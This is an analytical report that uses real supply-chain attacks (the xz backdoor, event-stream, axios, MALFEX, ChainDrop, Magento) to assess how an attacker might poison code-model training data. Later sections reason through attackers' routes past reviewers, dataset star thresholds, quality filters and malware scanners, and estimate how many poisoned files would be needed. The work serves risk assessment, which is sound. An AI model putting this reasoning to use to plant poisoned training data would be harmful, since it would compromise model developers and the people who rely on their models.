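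Release archives for projects like xz normally contain extra build scripts that a program generates during packaging, so a difference between the archive and the repository was no reason for alarm. The malicious script was an altered copy of a standard one.

The way the xz backdoor was hidden is a poor precedent for data poisoning, because the attacker put the code where nobody would read it, and a poisoner needs the training program to read it. A crawler that copies GitHub repositories would have missed the script in the release archive, and the usual filters would have removed the binary files. A code model trained on the xz repository in March 2024 would therefore have learned from Jia Tan's ordinary code but almost nothing from the backdoor. An attacker targeting models would have had to hide something in that ordinary code, in plain text that Collin could see, which would have been harder,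 judging by his notes.

### Five hurried weeks

Gentoo users began reporting crashes in version 5.6.0 on the day of its release, apparently because of a genuine bug in the ifunc code. On 4 March, Red Hat's developers started seeing errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks programs for memory errors. The backdoor caused these errors. On 8 March, Jia Tan made a change that purported to fix them but was a distraction. The actual fix came on 9 March, in new versions of the two test files. Jia Tan said that the original files had used random data and that the new ones would be easier to reproduce. Version 5.6.1 came out the same day.

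Meanwhile, the attacker was trying to get the new version into as many distributions as possible. Jia Tan began emailing a Fedora developer, Richard W.M. Jones, three days after the first release. On 25 March, Hans Jansen asked Debian to take version 5.6.1. Within about a day, two more unknown accounts supported the request, and one claimed that the Valgrind errors were holding up their work. When a Debian contributor objected to someone other than the package's maintainer making such a large update, one of these accounts answered that the maintainer hadn't uploaded anything in five years. Jonathan Corbet, of the Linux news site LWN.net, thought that Debian's lack of an active xz maintainer might have helped the attacker. Debian updated to 5.6.1 on 27 March, and the next day Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to do the same.

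On 29 February, a developer proposed that the systemd library stop loading liblzma, as part of a general effort to reduce its dependencies. Systemd's maintainers accepted the change on 5 March. Once distributions adopted it, code in xz would no longer run inside sshd, so the backdoor would be useless there. Cox reports that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont suggested the attacker had seen this coming and therefore moved faster.

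The dates only partly support Beaumont. The proposal came six days after Jia Tan added the backdoor files, so it can't have prompted the attack. Systemd's developers had mentioned the idea twice in late January, but if Przymus and Durieux are right about 22 January, the attacker had probably started by then. Przymus and Durieux also suggest that the attacker wanted to get into the Red Hat and Debian releases due that spring. Both explanations could be true. The systemd change better explains the rush in March than the decision to attack in February.

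Jia Tan had spent more than two years getting into position, and an unrelated cleanup of systemd nearly made that position worthless. Waiting carries this risk even for an attacker who has chosen a target carefully and can watch its development in public.

Some of the attacker's other activity was probably meant for later use. In late February, the attacker disabled Landlock, a Linux feature that limits what a program can access, by putting a misplaced full stop in one of the project's build files. The change was unrelated to sshd, and Cox couldn't tell what it was for. On 20 March, Collin sent the Linux kernel's developers a patch that listed Jia Tan alongside himself as a maintainer of the kernel's xz code. Cox found no sign that Collin knew about the attack, but the listing would have given the attacker a way to send changes to the kernel.

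### Half a second

Freund works on the PostgreSQL database and was running performance tests on a machine with Debian's unstable version, which receives new software first. He noticed that ssh logins were using a surprising amount of processor time. A failed login that used to take 0.299 seconds now took 0.807 seconds. He had also seen some odd Valgrind errors over the previous weeks.

Freund compared what the processor did with the backdoor active and inactive, and traced the delay to liblzma. The malicious code was slow because it searched through lists of function names in memory at startup. Freund first assumed somebody had tampered with Debian's package. Then he found the same code in the official release archives, along with a line in the build script that wasn't in the repository. He wrote in his message that he was not a security researcher and that there was a lot he hadn't analysed.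 He told Debian and a private list for distributions' security staff on 28 March, and published his findings the next day.

Freund found the backdoor because it slowed logins. Neither code review nor suspicion of the Jia Tan account had exposed it. A better programmer, or one with more time, might have made the backdoor faster. But Freund could work out what was wrong only because the source code and its history were public. With a closed product, he could have done little more than report the slow logins and wait for an answer.

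By then the backdoored versions had been in Debian's unstable branch for about a month and in its testing branch for just over three weeks. They had also reached Fedora's development version and the beta of Fedora 40. Nearly all of these were pre-release systems. According to Schneier on Security, the discovery came weeks before the code would have become part of Debian and Red Hat Linux proper. No one is confirmed to have used the backdoor.

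But people who run pre-release systems include the developers who build Linux for everyone else. Corbet pointed out that the code must have run on many distribution maintainers' machines, and wondered whether the attacker had already got what they wanted from those. Because of that possibility, Debian halted its package builds and rebuilt the machines that ran them. No evidence has since emerged to support Corbet's worry, but it would be difficult to rule out because a backdoor that runs commands without a login can leave little trace.

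### Who was Jia Tan?

Nobody has publicly identified the attacker. FOSS Force's *The XZ Backdoor Long Con Chronicled in ‘Half a Second’* (July 2026) still described the attacker as unknown. FOSS Force recommended a new book about the case in the article, then added a correction that AI had probably written it.

The Jia Tan account built and signed the malicious releases. Freund thought it unlikely that someone had broken into an honest developer's computer, because the account had spent weeks discussing its supposed fixes on several mailing lists. The name is probably false. A connection to the project's chat channel on 29 March came through Singapore, but Securelist traced the address to a commercial VPN service, so it may not show where the user was.

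Many people suspect a government was behind the attack. The attacker was skilled, maintained several identities, and built a backdoor that only one key could open, which would suit an intelligence agency but also a criminal group that meant to sell access. The Intercept quoted a system administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who thought the long, careful effort was abnormally sophisticated but saw no indication whether a state, a hacking group or a lone developer was responsible.

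Attempts to identify the country behind the attack have relied heavily on time zones. Git records a local time for each commit, and a few of Jia Tan's are set two or three hours ahead of Greenwich instead of to East Asian time. Amateur investigators have used this to point to both Russia and Israel, so it does little to narrow down the country. Hess (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, observed that in many of these commits Collin had added Jia Tan's patch to the repository, which could have stamped it with his own time zone. Collin is Finnish, and Finland is two hours ahead of Greenwich in winter and three in summer. In his notes, Collin also gives mundane reasons for the odd times. Down (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, objected in the same discussion that nobody verifies these times, so any competent agency would have faked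 them.

According to Securelist, Jia Tan made the malicious commits of February and March 2024 at times of day that didn't match the account's earlier working pattern. Securelist suggests the attacker may have been rushing, a team may have been sharing the account, or somebody else may have been using it by then.

The most important uncertainty is whether Jia Tan was part of the operation from the beginning. Securelist lists three explanations. In two of them, a small team or one person planned the operation from the beginning. In the other, Jia Tan was a real volunteer who earned the position honestly, and a team got hold of him or manipulated him in early 2024. Kumar and Ens would then have been rude but not part of the operation. The case would also provide no evidence about attackers' willingness to wait, because they would have taken over a trusted developer and struck within weeks.

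Jia Tan was probably part of a planned infiltration from the start. If Jia Tan had begun as a genuine contributor, the complaints of 2022 would have had to come, by chance, from people with no other trace online, and Hans Jansen's patches of June 2023 would be unexplained. There would also have to be a real Jia Tan whom no friend, employer or former colleague has come forward to identify, even after newspapers around the world covered the story. A planned infiltration explains all of this more easily, but the evidence that the plan began in 2021 is circumstantial, and the early patches would look the same either way.

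### What one patient attacker can prove

Assuming the infiltration was planned, somebody kept up a false identity in one project for 847 days before adding the backdoor files. The second half of that period is more impressive, because any newcomer has to wait for a maintainer's trust, but Jia Tan already had commit rights by the end of 2022 and waited another 420 days. Some of that delay was useful, since Collin was still building the releases until early 2023, the ifunc code arrived only in June, and the backdoor must have taken a while to write. Even so, 246 days passed between the ifunc patches and the backdoor files, a delay that slow access alone does not explain.

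The wait was fairly comfortable, however. The attacker could see what access they had and could use it at any time. Nobody was looking for them, and until January 2024 they had done little or nothing that anyone could prove was malicious. They could have quit at almost any point and left behind only an abandoned account. The case doesn't show that the same person would wait as long for the less certain result of poisoning a training set.

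It is also not known how much work the operation took. Securelist credits the account with more than 500 patches to various projects since early 2022, or about 20 a month, many of them small. One person could have done this full-time or part-time, and the same people might have been running other identities in other projects. If xz was one of ten targets over those two years, it would have taken much less of their effort than if it was the only one, and nine other targets would remain to be found.

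Nealon searched xz and 19 comparable projects for newcomers who had begun merging their own changes without review. Of the 1,996 people who had submitted pull requests, the final search picked out four, including Jia Tan. The other three had innocent explanations. One had become a project's main maintainer after meeting the previous one in person. That contributor had merged 43 unreviewed changes, starting two months after arriving, and so looked more suspicious than Jia Tan in both the number of unreviewed merges and how soon they began.

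Nealon found nobody else, which is mildly reassuring, but the search covered only 19 projects. If one in seven such projects had a hidden attacker, a random sample of 19 would still contain none about one time in twenty. The search would also have missed anyone whose accomplice reviewed the changes, and anyone slower than Jia Tan, because it ignored people who had waited two years or more before merging their own work. Soon after the xz discovery, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, reported similar approaches to other projects and thought that xz was probably not an isolated case, but those approaches were suspicious emails, far less than an 847-day infiltration.

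Cox described xz as apparently the first serious known supply-chain attack on widely used open-source software, although an attacker had taken over event-stream, a popular npm package, in 2018. Xz is a single case, as Przymus and Durieux acknowledge about their own study, and the public knows about it because of a programming fault. An attacker who wrote a faster backdoor might still be using it, and one who gave up after a year of honest patches would look like any other volunteer who lost interest. Neither would appear in a count of known attacks, so having only one known case like xz is only weak evidence that such attackers are rare, and it doesn't show that they are common.

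## event-stream and other takeovers: how maintainers lose control

In 2018, a stranger took over event-stream, an npm package with about two million downloads a week, by emailing its maintainer and offering to maintain it. Harmful code reached users at most 61 days after that first contact, compared with 847 days for the xz attacker.

In 2011 Dominic Tarr published event-stream, which helps JavaScript programs handle data that arrives piece by piece. By 2018, according to Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018), he owned 422 npm packages and had not released a new version of event-stream for two years, though 3,931 other packages depended on it. In *statement on event-stream compromise* (dominictarr, 2018), he explained that he had made the package for fun, had long since moved on, and got nothing from maintaining it. He had shared publishing rights before, as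 npm developers commonly did, and the newcomer "looked like someone who was actually trying to help me".

Lasse Collin, the maintainer of xz, gave up control slowly under pressure from accounts that were probably sock puppets, while Dominic Tarr handed over event-stream without being pressured.

### The event-stream attack step by step

The newcomer used the name right9ctrl. Snyk's dates for the attack, all in 2018, are these:

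| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 August | "Antonio Macias" publishes flatmap-stream, a small and harmless package |
| 4 September | right9ctrl, now in control of event-stream, begins making harmless changes |
| 9 September | right9ctrl makes flatmap-stream a dependency and releases event-stream 3.3.6 |
| 16 September | right9ctrl removes the dependency and releases version 4.0.0 |
| 5 October | A harmful version of flatmap-stream, 0.1.1, appears on npm |
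| 29 October | A developer reports an odd warning |
| 20 November | Another developer reports a suspected attack |
| 26 November | npm removes flatmap-stream |

Adding flatmap-stream seemed reasonable because a user had asked for a "flatmap" function in event-stream in 2015, and Tarr had said he would accept one. Snyk speculates that the attacker found this exchange and planned the approach around it. Macias and right9ctrl were presumably the same person or working together.

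On 9 September, a line-by-line review of both packages would still have found nothing harmful. But right9ctrl had set event-stream to accept later compatible versions of flatmap-stream. When version 0.1.1 came out, new installations of event-stream 3.3.6 fetched it automatically, without any change to event-stream. By then, anyone who looked at event-stream's newest code would have seen version 4.0.0, which didn't use flatmap-stream.

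The harmful code was also missing from GitHub. The attacker put it only in the copy on npm, in a minified file, which is a compressed version of a program that people can barely read. It worked in three stages, as Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident*, describe:

1. The first stage took the description of whatever program was using the package and tried it as a decryption key. Only "A Secure Bitcoin Wallet", the description of a program called Copay, unlocked the rest.
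2. The second stage checked that Copay's developers were building a version for release, and if so added the third stage to the app.
3. The third stage ran on users' phones and computers. It looked for wallets holding more than 100 bitcoin (several hundred thousand dollars at the time) or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash, and sent their private keys to the attacker.

Copay depended on event-stream through two other packages, so its developers had never chosen it. In *STAMPing on event-stream*, Wayne counts about 2,700 dependencies in Copay and argues that auditing them all would waste most projects' time, since nearly every update is harmless and a reader would probably miss a harmful one.

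Copay confirmed that its versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0 contained the harmful code. Wayne gives 1 October as the date of the first release after Copay updated its dependencies, which is four days before flatmap-stream 0.1.1 existed. Either one of those dates is wrong, or the code got in with a later build.

The attacker had used an outdated decryption function that triggers a warning in newer versions of Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. Jayden Seric noticed the unexplained warning in nodemon, a tool that depended on event-stream, and reported it. Three weeks later Ayrton Sparling traced it to flatmap-stream. Tarr could not withdraw event-stream because he no longer had publishing rights. According to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018), npm's security team heard about the problem on the morning of 26 November, but Wayne found that people had written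 to npm's support address by the 22nd.

The visible part of the preparation lasted between 31 and 61 days, depending on when in August or early September right9ctrl first wrote to Tarr. The attacker must have done other work as well. Arvanitis and colleagues point out that the attacker knew Copay's build process in detail, and Snyk thought the whole operation had probably taken months. But the attacker spent most of that effort on Copay and very little on the maintainer.

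### Counting the days and the victims

The event-stream attack lasted 78 days, from 9 September to 26 November, according to the *event-stream* entry in one catalogue of attacks. For the first 26 days, flatmap-stream was harmless. The harmful version was available for 46 days before anyone reported it as an attack, and for 52 before npm removed it.

The same catalogue lists 8,000,000 affected users. The figure seems to come from Snyk's *Malicious code found in npm package event-stream downloaded 8 million times* (2018), which counts downloads of flatmap-stream since September (nearly 8 million) rather than users. That count also starts too early; if downloads were steady, about 5.3 million came after 5 October. CNCF's *The event-stream vulnerability* gives a higher figure, over 12 million, but this looks like eight weeks of downloads for all versions of event-stream, including those that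 never used flatmap-stream.

None of these figures is a count of people. A company's build server may download the same package many times a day. On nearly all the machines that downloaded the code, it did nothing because it couldn't decrypt itself. The people at risk were Copay users with an affected version, and the thieves wanted keys only from those with very large balances. Arvanitis and colleagues say the attack directly affected "several users".

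Event-stream is a better parallel than xz for a code model backdoored to attack a single target. The attacker spread code to millions of machines so that it would act on one program, Copay, whose description served as the trigger. Someone poisoning a model could likewise choose a trigger that appears only in one company's code. But Copay's source was public, so the attacker could see that it depended on event-stream and test the attack on a copy. A poisoner would have to guess which model the company's programmers would use.

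### The OpenJS emails

In 2024, soon after the xz discovery, somebody made a similar request to the OpenJS Foundation, a non-profit that hosts 35 JavaScript projects, including jQuery. *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering* (Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam) describes a series of similar emails sent under different names. The senders urged the foundation to fix unspecified critical vulnerabilities in one of its popular projects and asked to be made maintainers, though they had done little work on it. The foundation gave none of them access. Its staff noticed a similar pattern in two popular projects hosted elsewhere and reported their concerns to OpenJS leaders and the US government's cybersecurity agency.

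The emails went to a council that oversees many projects, so no single tired volunteer had to decide, and members could compare the messages. The project already had security policies, and news of the xz backdoor had just made maintainers wary. Any of these might have been enough to stop the takeover. The request was also easy to refuse because the senders asked for control without offering any work.

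Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam see a strong resemblance between these emails and Jia Tan's approach. But Jia Tan had been sending useful patches for half a year before Collin first mentioned a bigger role. The emails are more like the complaints Collin received from Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens, but no helpful contributor accompanied them. Nobody has publicly identified the senders or shown that they meant any harm. They may only have wanted a famous project on their CVs.

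### Four npm attacks and a North Korean group

More recent attacks have mostly not involved a maintainer handing over control. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* (July 2026) links the compromises of the npm packages typo-crypto (March 2025), debug and chalk (September 2025), and axios (March 2026) to one group, which Microsoft calls Sapphire Sleet. Amazon's analysts made the link with medium confidence, based on shared code, methods and servers. Google and Microsoft had already blamed North Korean hackers for the axios compromise, as The Record reported, but the other three attributions were new.

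Amazon's report originally suggested that the group had deceived a maintainer in all four cases. A correction on 11 August limited this to debug, chalk and axios. The group planted a malicious file in typo-crypto, but Amazon does not explain how the group got access. Few people downloaded the package, and the analysts think the attack was a rehearsal. The malicious versions of debug and chalk spread much more widely. They reached about one in ten cloud environments within two hours, according to the security company Wiz, which Amazon cites.

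Amazon gives no preparation time for any of the four, but axios's lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, says the deception began about two weeks before the attack on 31 March (quoted in Openwall, 2026). The Hacker News (2026) reported that someone posing as the founder of a well-known company invited him to a convincing Slack workspace, with the company's branding and channels full of LinkedIn posts. The deception also involved a Microsoft Teams meeting. The attackers got malware onto his computer, stole his npm credentials and used them to publish two malicious versions of axios, which had over 70 million downloads a week according to Microsoft (2026).

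| Case | How the attacker got control | Preparation time |
|---|---|---|
| xz utils | Useful work, probably with help from sock puppets | 847 days |
| event-stream | An offer to help | 31–61 days |
| axios | A fake company, then malware and stolen credentials | About two weeks |
| debug and chalk | Deception of a maintainer | Unknown |
| typo-crypto | Unknown | Unknown |

The Amazon analysts place debug, chalk and axios in the same tradition as xz because in each case the attacker treated legitimacy as "an asset to be spent once". That fits xz well, but in axios the legitimacy belonged to Saayman, and the attackers took about two weeks to steal it. The analysts also report a type of attack closer to xz, in which someone publishes a useful package and maintains it honestly for weeks or months before turning it malicious. They name no examples, and even months would be much quicker than xz.

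Sapphire Sleet has state backing and could presumably wait. It took a year to get from typo-crypto to axios, but it used that time to improve its methods and carried out two successful attacks along the way. Amazon describes the group's motive as financial, so its choices are weaker evidence of how a state would behave if it wanted to sabotage another country's software. Still, they fit the sceptics' view that attackers take the easiest route that works, and stealing a maintainer's account is usually easier than becoming a maintainer.

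### What reviewers catch

After the handover, right9ctrl could change event-stream without anyone's approval, whereas a contributor without that control has to get each change past a reviewer. Two researchers at the University of Minnesota made the best-known attempt to measure how hard that is, and later withdrew their paper.

*On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, by Wu and Lu, describes a test of the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. In August 2020, Wu and Lu used false identities to email the developers three small patches, which they called "hypocrite commits". Each patch fixed a minor fault and introduced a more serious one. Wu and Lu say in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)* (2020) that as soon as a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, they pointed out the flaw and sent a correct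 version. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board later found that none of the buggy code had reached the main kernel, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*.

Three patches are too few to show how often review fails, and the number is uncertain. *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (Machek, 2021) quotes the board's list of five emails sent from false identities that month.

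The paper's other evidence is more useful. Wu and Lu looked at patches from 2015 to 2020 that contained a use-after-free error, in which a program goes on using a piece of memory after giving it up. They compared the errors that reviewers had stopped with those that had got into the kernel:

catch rate = errors caught in review ÷ (errors caught in review + errors merged)

The baseline rate was 56.6%. For errors that depended on the timing of tasks running at once, it fell to 19.4%.

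The real rates could be higher or lower than these. Wu and Lu call them upper bounds because some merged errors are still undiscovered, but they may also have missed some catches, since there might be no record of one if a maintainer ignored a bad patch or its author quietly corrected it. These were also mostly honest mistakes, and someone introducing errors on purpose could favour the kind that reviewers tend to miss.

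Wu and Lu add that an attacker whose patch fails can simply try another. At the baseline rate, three independent tries would give an 82% chance of at least one success. Their university's experience suggests that the attempts would not be independent. In April 2021 a senior kernel maintainer banned its contributions, and developers then re-reviewed 435 commits associated with it, as Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* reported. Machek pointed out that the university had deceived nobody in 2021. In their withdrawal letter, Wu and Lu (2021) acknowledged that they should not have experimented on the kernel's developers without consent.

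Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026) write in *Not In My Git Yard* that only luck and manual review have stopped the known attempts to backdoor widely used projects. For xz and event-stream, it was mostly luck. Review seems to be a much better defence against a stranger, who needs approval for each change, than against a maintainer, who can make changes without it.

### Does a poisoner need a maintainer's trust?

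Somebody who wants to poison a code model can avoid both reviewers and maintainers by publishing their own repository. The Stack v3, a large public dataset of code, included original repositories with no stars. An attacker therefore doesn't need anyone's trust to get code into a dataset like that one, and trust helps only if it makes the poison more effective.

A hijacked project's reputation alone does little to help an attacker poison a code model. Event-stream had over 2,000 stars when right9ctrl took it over, but the daVinci-LLM project required only ten for a repository to enter its training data, and anyone can buy ten stars. Reputation would matter more if a model developer trained repeatedly on code from popular projects.

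Quality filters don't give trusted projects much of an advantage either. The filter ByteDance describes for its Seed-Coder model scores the text of a file, so a stranger's tidy code should score as well as a maintainer's. Approval matters more for pull requests, because StarCoder 2's developers kept only those that a project had approved or merged. But a poisoner could open a pull request in their own repository and approve it from a second account. Getting a trusted maintainer's approval is worth the effort to a poisoner only if the model's developer checks which project gave it.

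Copies are more promising, though indirectly. Event-stream had 139 forks, but deduplication would reduce identical files to a single example, probably the maintainer's version.

Programmers also copy code by imitating examples. right9ctrl's first harmless changes to event-stream included usage examples. If the official examples for a popular library included an insecure setting, programmers might repeat it in thousands of programs. Those programs would differ enough to remain after deduplication, and none could be traced to the attacker. This attack is speculative, and its obvious drawback for the attacker is that any of the many people who read the examples might object.

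The need for many examples makes review a serious obstacle. Banerjee and Aarne's calculation about training filters starts from 250 poisoned documents. Suppose that an outside contributor had to get each of those past a reviewer with the kernel's baseline catch rate:

250 ÷ (1 − 0.566) ≈ 576 submissions

About 326 of them would fail. Poisoned code doesn't have to contain memory errors, so the kernel's rate is only a rough guide. But even a reviewer who caught 5% would stop about 13, and after the first few were caught, someone would probably review everything else the contributor had sent.

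An attacker who becomes a maintainer avoids that problem but may have too few files to poison. Event-stream contained about two dozen, so an attacker would need a larger project or several small ones. Stealing an account, as in axios, is even less suitable. The thief can publish a malicious release on npm, but somebody will probably notice and remove it quickly, and a poisoner needs the altered code to stay in a public repository until a crawler collects it.

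For most poisoners, it would therefore not be worth spending two years to earn one maintainer's trust. But the event-stream attacker gained control just by emailing the maintainer. An attacker could send the same request to a dozen neglected projects, or start some useful packages and let them gather users honestly, and then edit them with nobody checking. Either approach would bring only a modest benefit, but it would also take little effort.

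A maintainer's trusted position is most useful to an attacker who wants to affect how people use one particular library. A model's knowledge of a library has to come largely from that library's code and documentation and from programs written by people who followed them. A stranger could publish hundreds of files recommending an unsafe way to use the library, but those files would compete with the official instructions, which the maintainer can change.

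## How long malicious code goes unnoticed, and what reveals it

Malicious code has stayed in public packages for between a few hours and about six years before anyone reported it. A data poisoner needs the planted files to stay up until a crawler collects them, and after that needs nobody to connect them with what the model does.

### Months in one sample, hours in another

*Backstabber's Knife Collection* compared the upload dates of 174 malicious packages with the dates of the advisories that exposed them. Attackers had published the packages on npm, PyPI and RubyGems between November 2015 and November 2019. The median time to discovery was 67 days, but the mean was 209 because some packages went undetected for years. The longest time was 1,216 days, for rpc-websocket, an npm package that someone had taken over after its owner abandoned it. The shortest was minus one day, because the advisory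 came before the upload. That package included a copy of code already known to be malicious.

The true median may have been shorter. The researchers knew of 469 malicious packages but could get the code of only 174, often from mirrors and internet archives, because registries delete malware. An archive is more likely to have copied a package that was up for a year than one up for an hour.

*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports a very different figure from a newer sample. It reconstructs 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 in which someone used a maintainer's stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of an existing package. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and the longest known time was 2.5 days. These are times to removal, so the first reports probably came sooner.

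The two samples contain different kinds of attack, so they don't show that defenders cut detection time from months to hours in a few years. The newer sample consists of hijacked packages, many of them very popular, and includes one attack from 2018. Most of the packages in the older sample (61%) were typosquats, which reach only people who get a package's name wrong.

An obscure package has few users who might notice malicious code in it. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a PyPI package that stole Amazon cloud credentials and stayed available from March 2021 until it was discovered in November 2024. It was downloaded 37,100 times in those 44 months, while Axios, one of the hijacked npm packages, gets that many downloads in less than six minutes.

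The longer a poisoned file stays up, the more likely a crawler is to collect it. If a crawler takes one snapshot a year at an unpredictable moment, a file that is up for 3.1 hours has about a 1 in 2,800 chance of being included. A file that nobody looks at can stay up through several crawls.

### Five attacks compared

| Attack | Preparation time | Time to discovery | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|
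| xz utils | 847 days | 33 days | Slow logins |
| event-stream | 31–61 days | 46 days | A warning about an outdated function |
| MALFEX (npm) | None known | Up to about 26 months for the main package | Research by security companies |
| ChainDrop (npm) | Unknown | A day or less | Unclear, but the worm posted stolen data in public |
| Magento extensions | Unknown | Between two and six years | Attackers started using the backdoor |

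The xz attacker prepared for far longer than any other attacker in the table is known to have, yet the backdoor was discovered within five weeks. The preparation got the attacker into an important project, where a backdoor had many more chances to cause a problem that someone would notice. Five attacks chosen for their variety can't establish a rule, but patience and skill do little to explain why some of these attacks went unnoticed for so long.

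MALFEX is a campaign of 12 npm packages, apparently published by one person from August 2023 onwards. According to The Hacker News' *Eight Malicious npm Packages Downloaded 40,767 Times Deliver Overlord RAT and Stealer* (2026), security companies flagged eight of them as malicious. The packages installed programs that stole passwords or gave the attacker remote control of Windows computers. One package, function-flag, accounted for 37,419 of the eight packages' 40,767 downloads. It draws large letters out of text characters. Its latest version contains a hidden routine that runs when the "Bloody" font is chosen, and the package's own installation script chooses that font.

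The attacker made little effort to hide. The description of the function-flag package credits "the Malfex team" and names its owner. The package first appeared in July 2024, and *MALFEX npm Attack Spreads Windows RAT, Steals Discord and Browser Data* (Ahmed, 2026) reported the campaign on 30 September 2026. If the package was malicious from its first release and nobody had reported it earlier, it lasted about 26 months. Its latest version had been up for almost 14 months. Counting from the campaign's start would give a longer time, but the earliest package may have been one of the four that nobody has flagged.

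The ChainDrop worm was discovered on the day it was released. On 4 August 2026, attackers took over the GitHub account of a maintainer of keyv, a storage library with about 127 million downloads a week. They used it to release a worm, a program that spreads by itself, which stole developers' credentials and used them to infect more packages. Microsoft published an analysis the same day, which is linked in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026). That article put the number of infected packages at more than 430 by the next day. The worm uploaded the encrypted credentials to public GitHub repositories with the description "Shai-Hulud: Here We Go Again", a reference to an earlier npm worm. The attackers were evidently not trying to stay hidden, and may not have needed to, since stolen credentials are useful within minutes.

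**The Magento backdoor** lasted longest. Magento is an open-source platform for online shops, and many shops add extensions from other companies. Sansec's *Backdoor found in popular ecommerce components* (2025) reports that attackers broke into the download servers of three such companies, Tigren, Meetanshi and Magesolution, and added a fake licence check to their extensions. The fake check let an attacker run code on a shop's server. The affected versions came out between 2019 and 2022, but Sansec found no use of the backdoor before 20 April 2025. Sansec published its report 11 days later, on 1 May, and estimated that 500 to 1,000 shops were running affected software.

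Tigren at first denied that anyone had hacked it, and Meetanshi admitted a break-in but said its software was untouched. Both then gave The Stack accounts closer to Sansec's, which it reported in *dormant software backdoor wakes up puts hundreds of ecommerce stores at risk*. Tigren said it had found the backdoor in an old version of one extension, and Meetanshi said hackers had put malware into some of its products in 2019. Magesolution did not reply to Sansec.

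The Magento backdoor was real and lay dormant for years, but the delay may not have been planned. Andrew Henwood, the founder of a security company, told The Stack that it was either a very long-term strategy or malware that somebody had forgotten and then rediscovered. The 2019 versions required no password, so someone other than the original attacker could have used them in 2025. The case shows that a backdoor can survive for six years, but it is poor evidence that an attacker will wait that long.

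### The attacks nobody has found

These figures cover only attacks that somebody discovered, so they make discovery look faster than it is.

Suppose that attackers start new attacks at a steady rate for two years. Each attack continues until somebody finds it, and an undiscovered attack is equally likely to be found on any day, however old it is. The daily chance is such that an attack takes three years on average to find. Discoveries are independent, so finding one attack doesn't lead to another. At the end of the two years, a researcher collects every attack found so far. The share of all attacks in the collection is

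1 − (3 ÷ 2) × (1 − e^(−2/3)) ≈ 0.27

The researcher's collection includes only 27% of the attacks, and these took 0.6 years on average to find, a fifth of the true average. The measurements are correct, but the collection is missing the slow discoveries. An attack that began six months before the end of the period, for example, is included only if somebody found it within six months.

The average in the collection is also very weak evidence of the true average. If attacks took 30 years on average to find instead of three, the researcher would have about 3% of them, and the average among those would be 0.66 years. A tenfold increase in the true average would change the published figure by less than a month.

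The bias also makes quickly discovered attacks look more typical than they are. Suppose half of all attacks take a month on average to find and the other half take three years. After two years of steady attacks, people will have found 96% of the first kind and 27% of the second, so about 78% of the known attacks will be of the first kind. Somebody who studied only the known attacks would think most attackers are careless.

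*Backstabber's Knife Collection* underrepresents malicious packages that went unnoticed for a long time, because its data was last updated in January 2020. It could include a package uploaded in November 2019 only if someone exposed the package within about three months. The bias is weaker for packages from 2015 and 2016, which had several years to be discovered.

One remedy is to search for malicious packages instead of waiting for reports. *MalGuard* (2025) ran a detection tool on all 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI between 21 December 2024 and 28 January 2025. The tool flagged 144, and human reviewers confirmed that 113 were malicious, or about one in 570. That is a minimum, because nobody reviewed the roughly 64,200 packages the tool didn't flag.

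Searches for malicious code also tend to cover the same places. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) found that npm and PyPI account for 99% of reports of deliberately malicious code in open-source packages. Attackers certainly favor both registries, but researchers probably also search them most. Malicious code can also appear outside them, as the xz backdoor did.

The example's least realistic assumption is that the chance of discovery stays constant. Nobody reported the Magento backdoor for years, and then Sansec exposed it within 11 days of its first known use. For a dormant backdoor, the chance of discovery may stay close to zero until the attacker uses it. A researcher who corrected the figures using a constant rate would still underestimate how many dormant backdoors exist.

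### What would expose a poisoned file?

People usually discover malicious software through its effects. The xz backdoor slowed down logins and caused errors in a memory-checking tool. The malicious code in event-stream triggered a warning in another program. Malware that steals data has to send it somewhere, so a company that monitors its network traffic might notice. Stealing data was the main purpose of 55% of the packages in *Backstabber's Knife Collection*.

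Unlike a malicious package, a poisoned training file can affect a model without anyone running it. If a programmer did run it, it would probably work. For example, a file meant to teach a model a weak encryption setting still encrypts data, without any delay, error message or suspicious connection.

Most of the automatic tools that search registries for malware would have little to detect in a file left in a repository for a crawler to collect, because the file doesn't attack when it is installed or first loaded. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) describes a tool that found 219 new malicious packages on PyPI. Of these, 94.4% attacked on installation and another 4.2% when a program first loaded them.

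The MalGuard search flagged 31 harmless packages. Of these, 25 were test demos that used suspicious functions, such as those for fetching web pages and running other programs, and the other six were pranks. These false alarms suggest that such a tool flags code that acts like malware. It could therefore miss a poisoned file, which can be harmful for a model to learn from without acting like malware.

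The remaining option is to read the code, either by eye or with tools that look for insecure code without running it. Anyone who knows what to look for can spot a weak setting. But public code is full of weak settings that programmers chose by mistake, so one more wouldn't suggest an attack. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* makes the same point about software, noting that malicious and accidentally vulnerable code can look identical and differ only in what the author intended.

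Accidental flaws are therefore a better guide than malware to how long a poisoned file might go unnoticed. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) measured the time between the release of an npm package's first vulnerable version and the publication of the vulnerability in a public database. The median was about 71 months, over 30 times the 67-day median for malicious packages in the older sample. Critical flaws took slightly longer than others.

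The comparison is imperfect. These flaws were in packages published for other people to install, which gives researchers a reason to examine them. A poisoner's repository may have no users, which would make poisoned files even harder to find. But an accidental flaw can be a single line in a large program, while a poisoner probably needs to repeat the same bad idea in hundreds of files, which could make it easier to notice.

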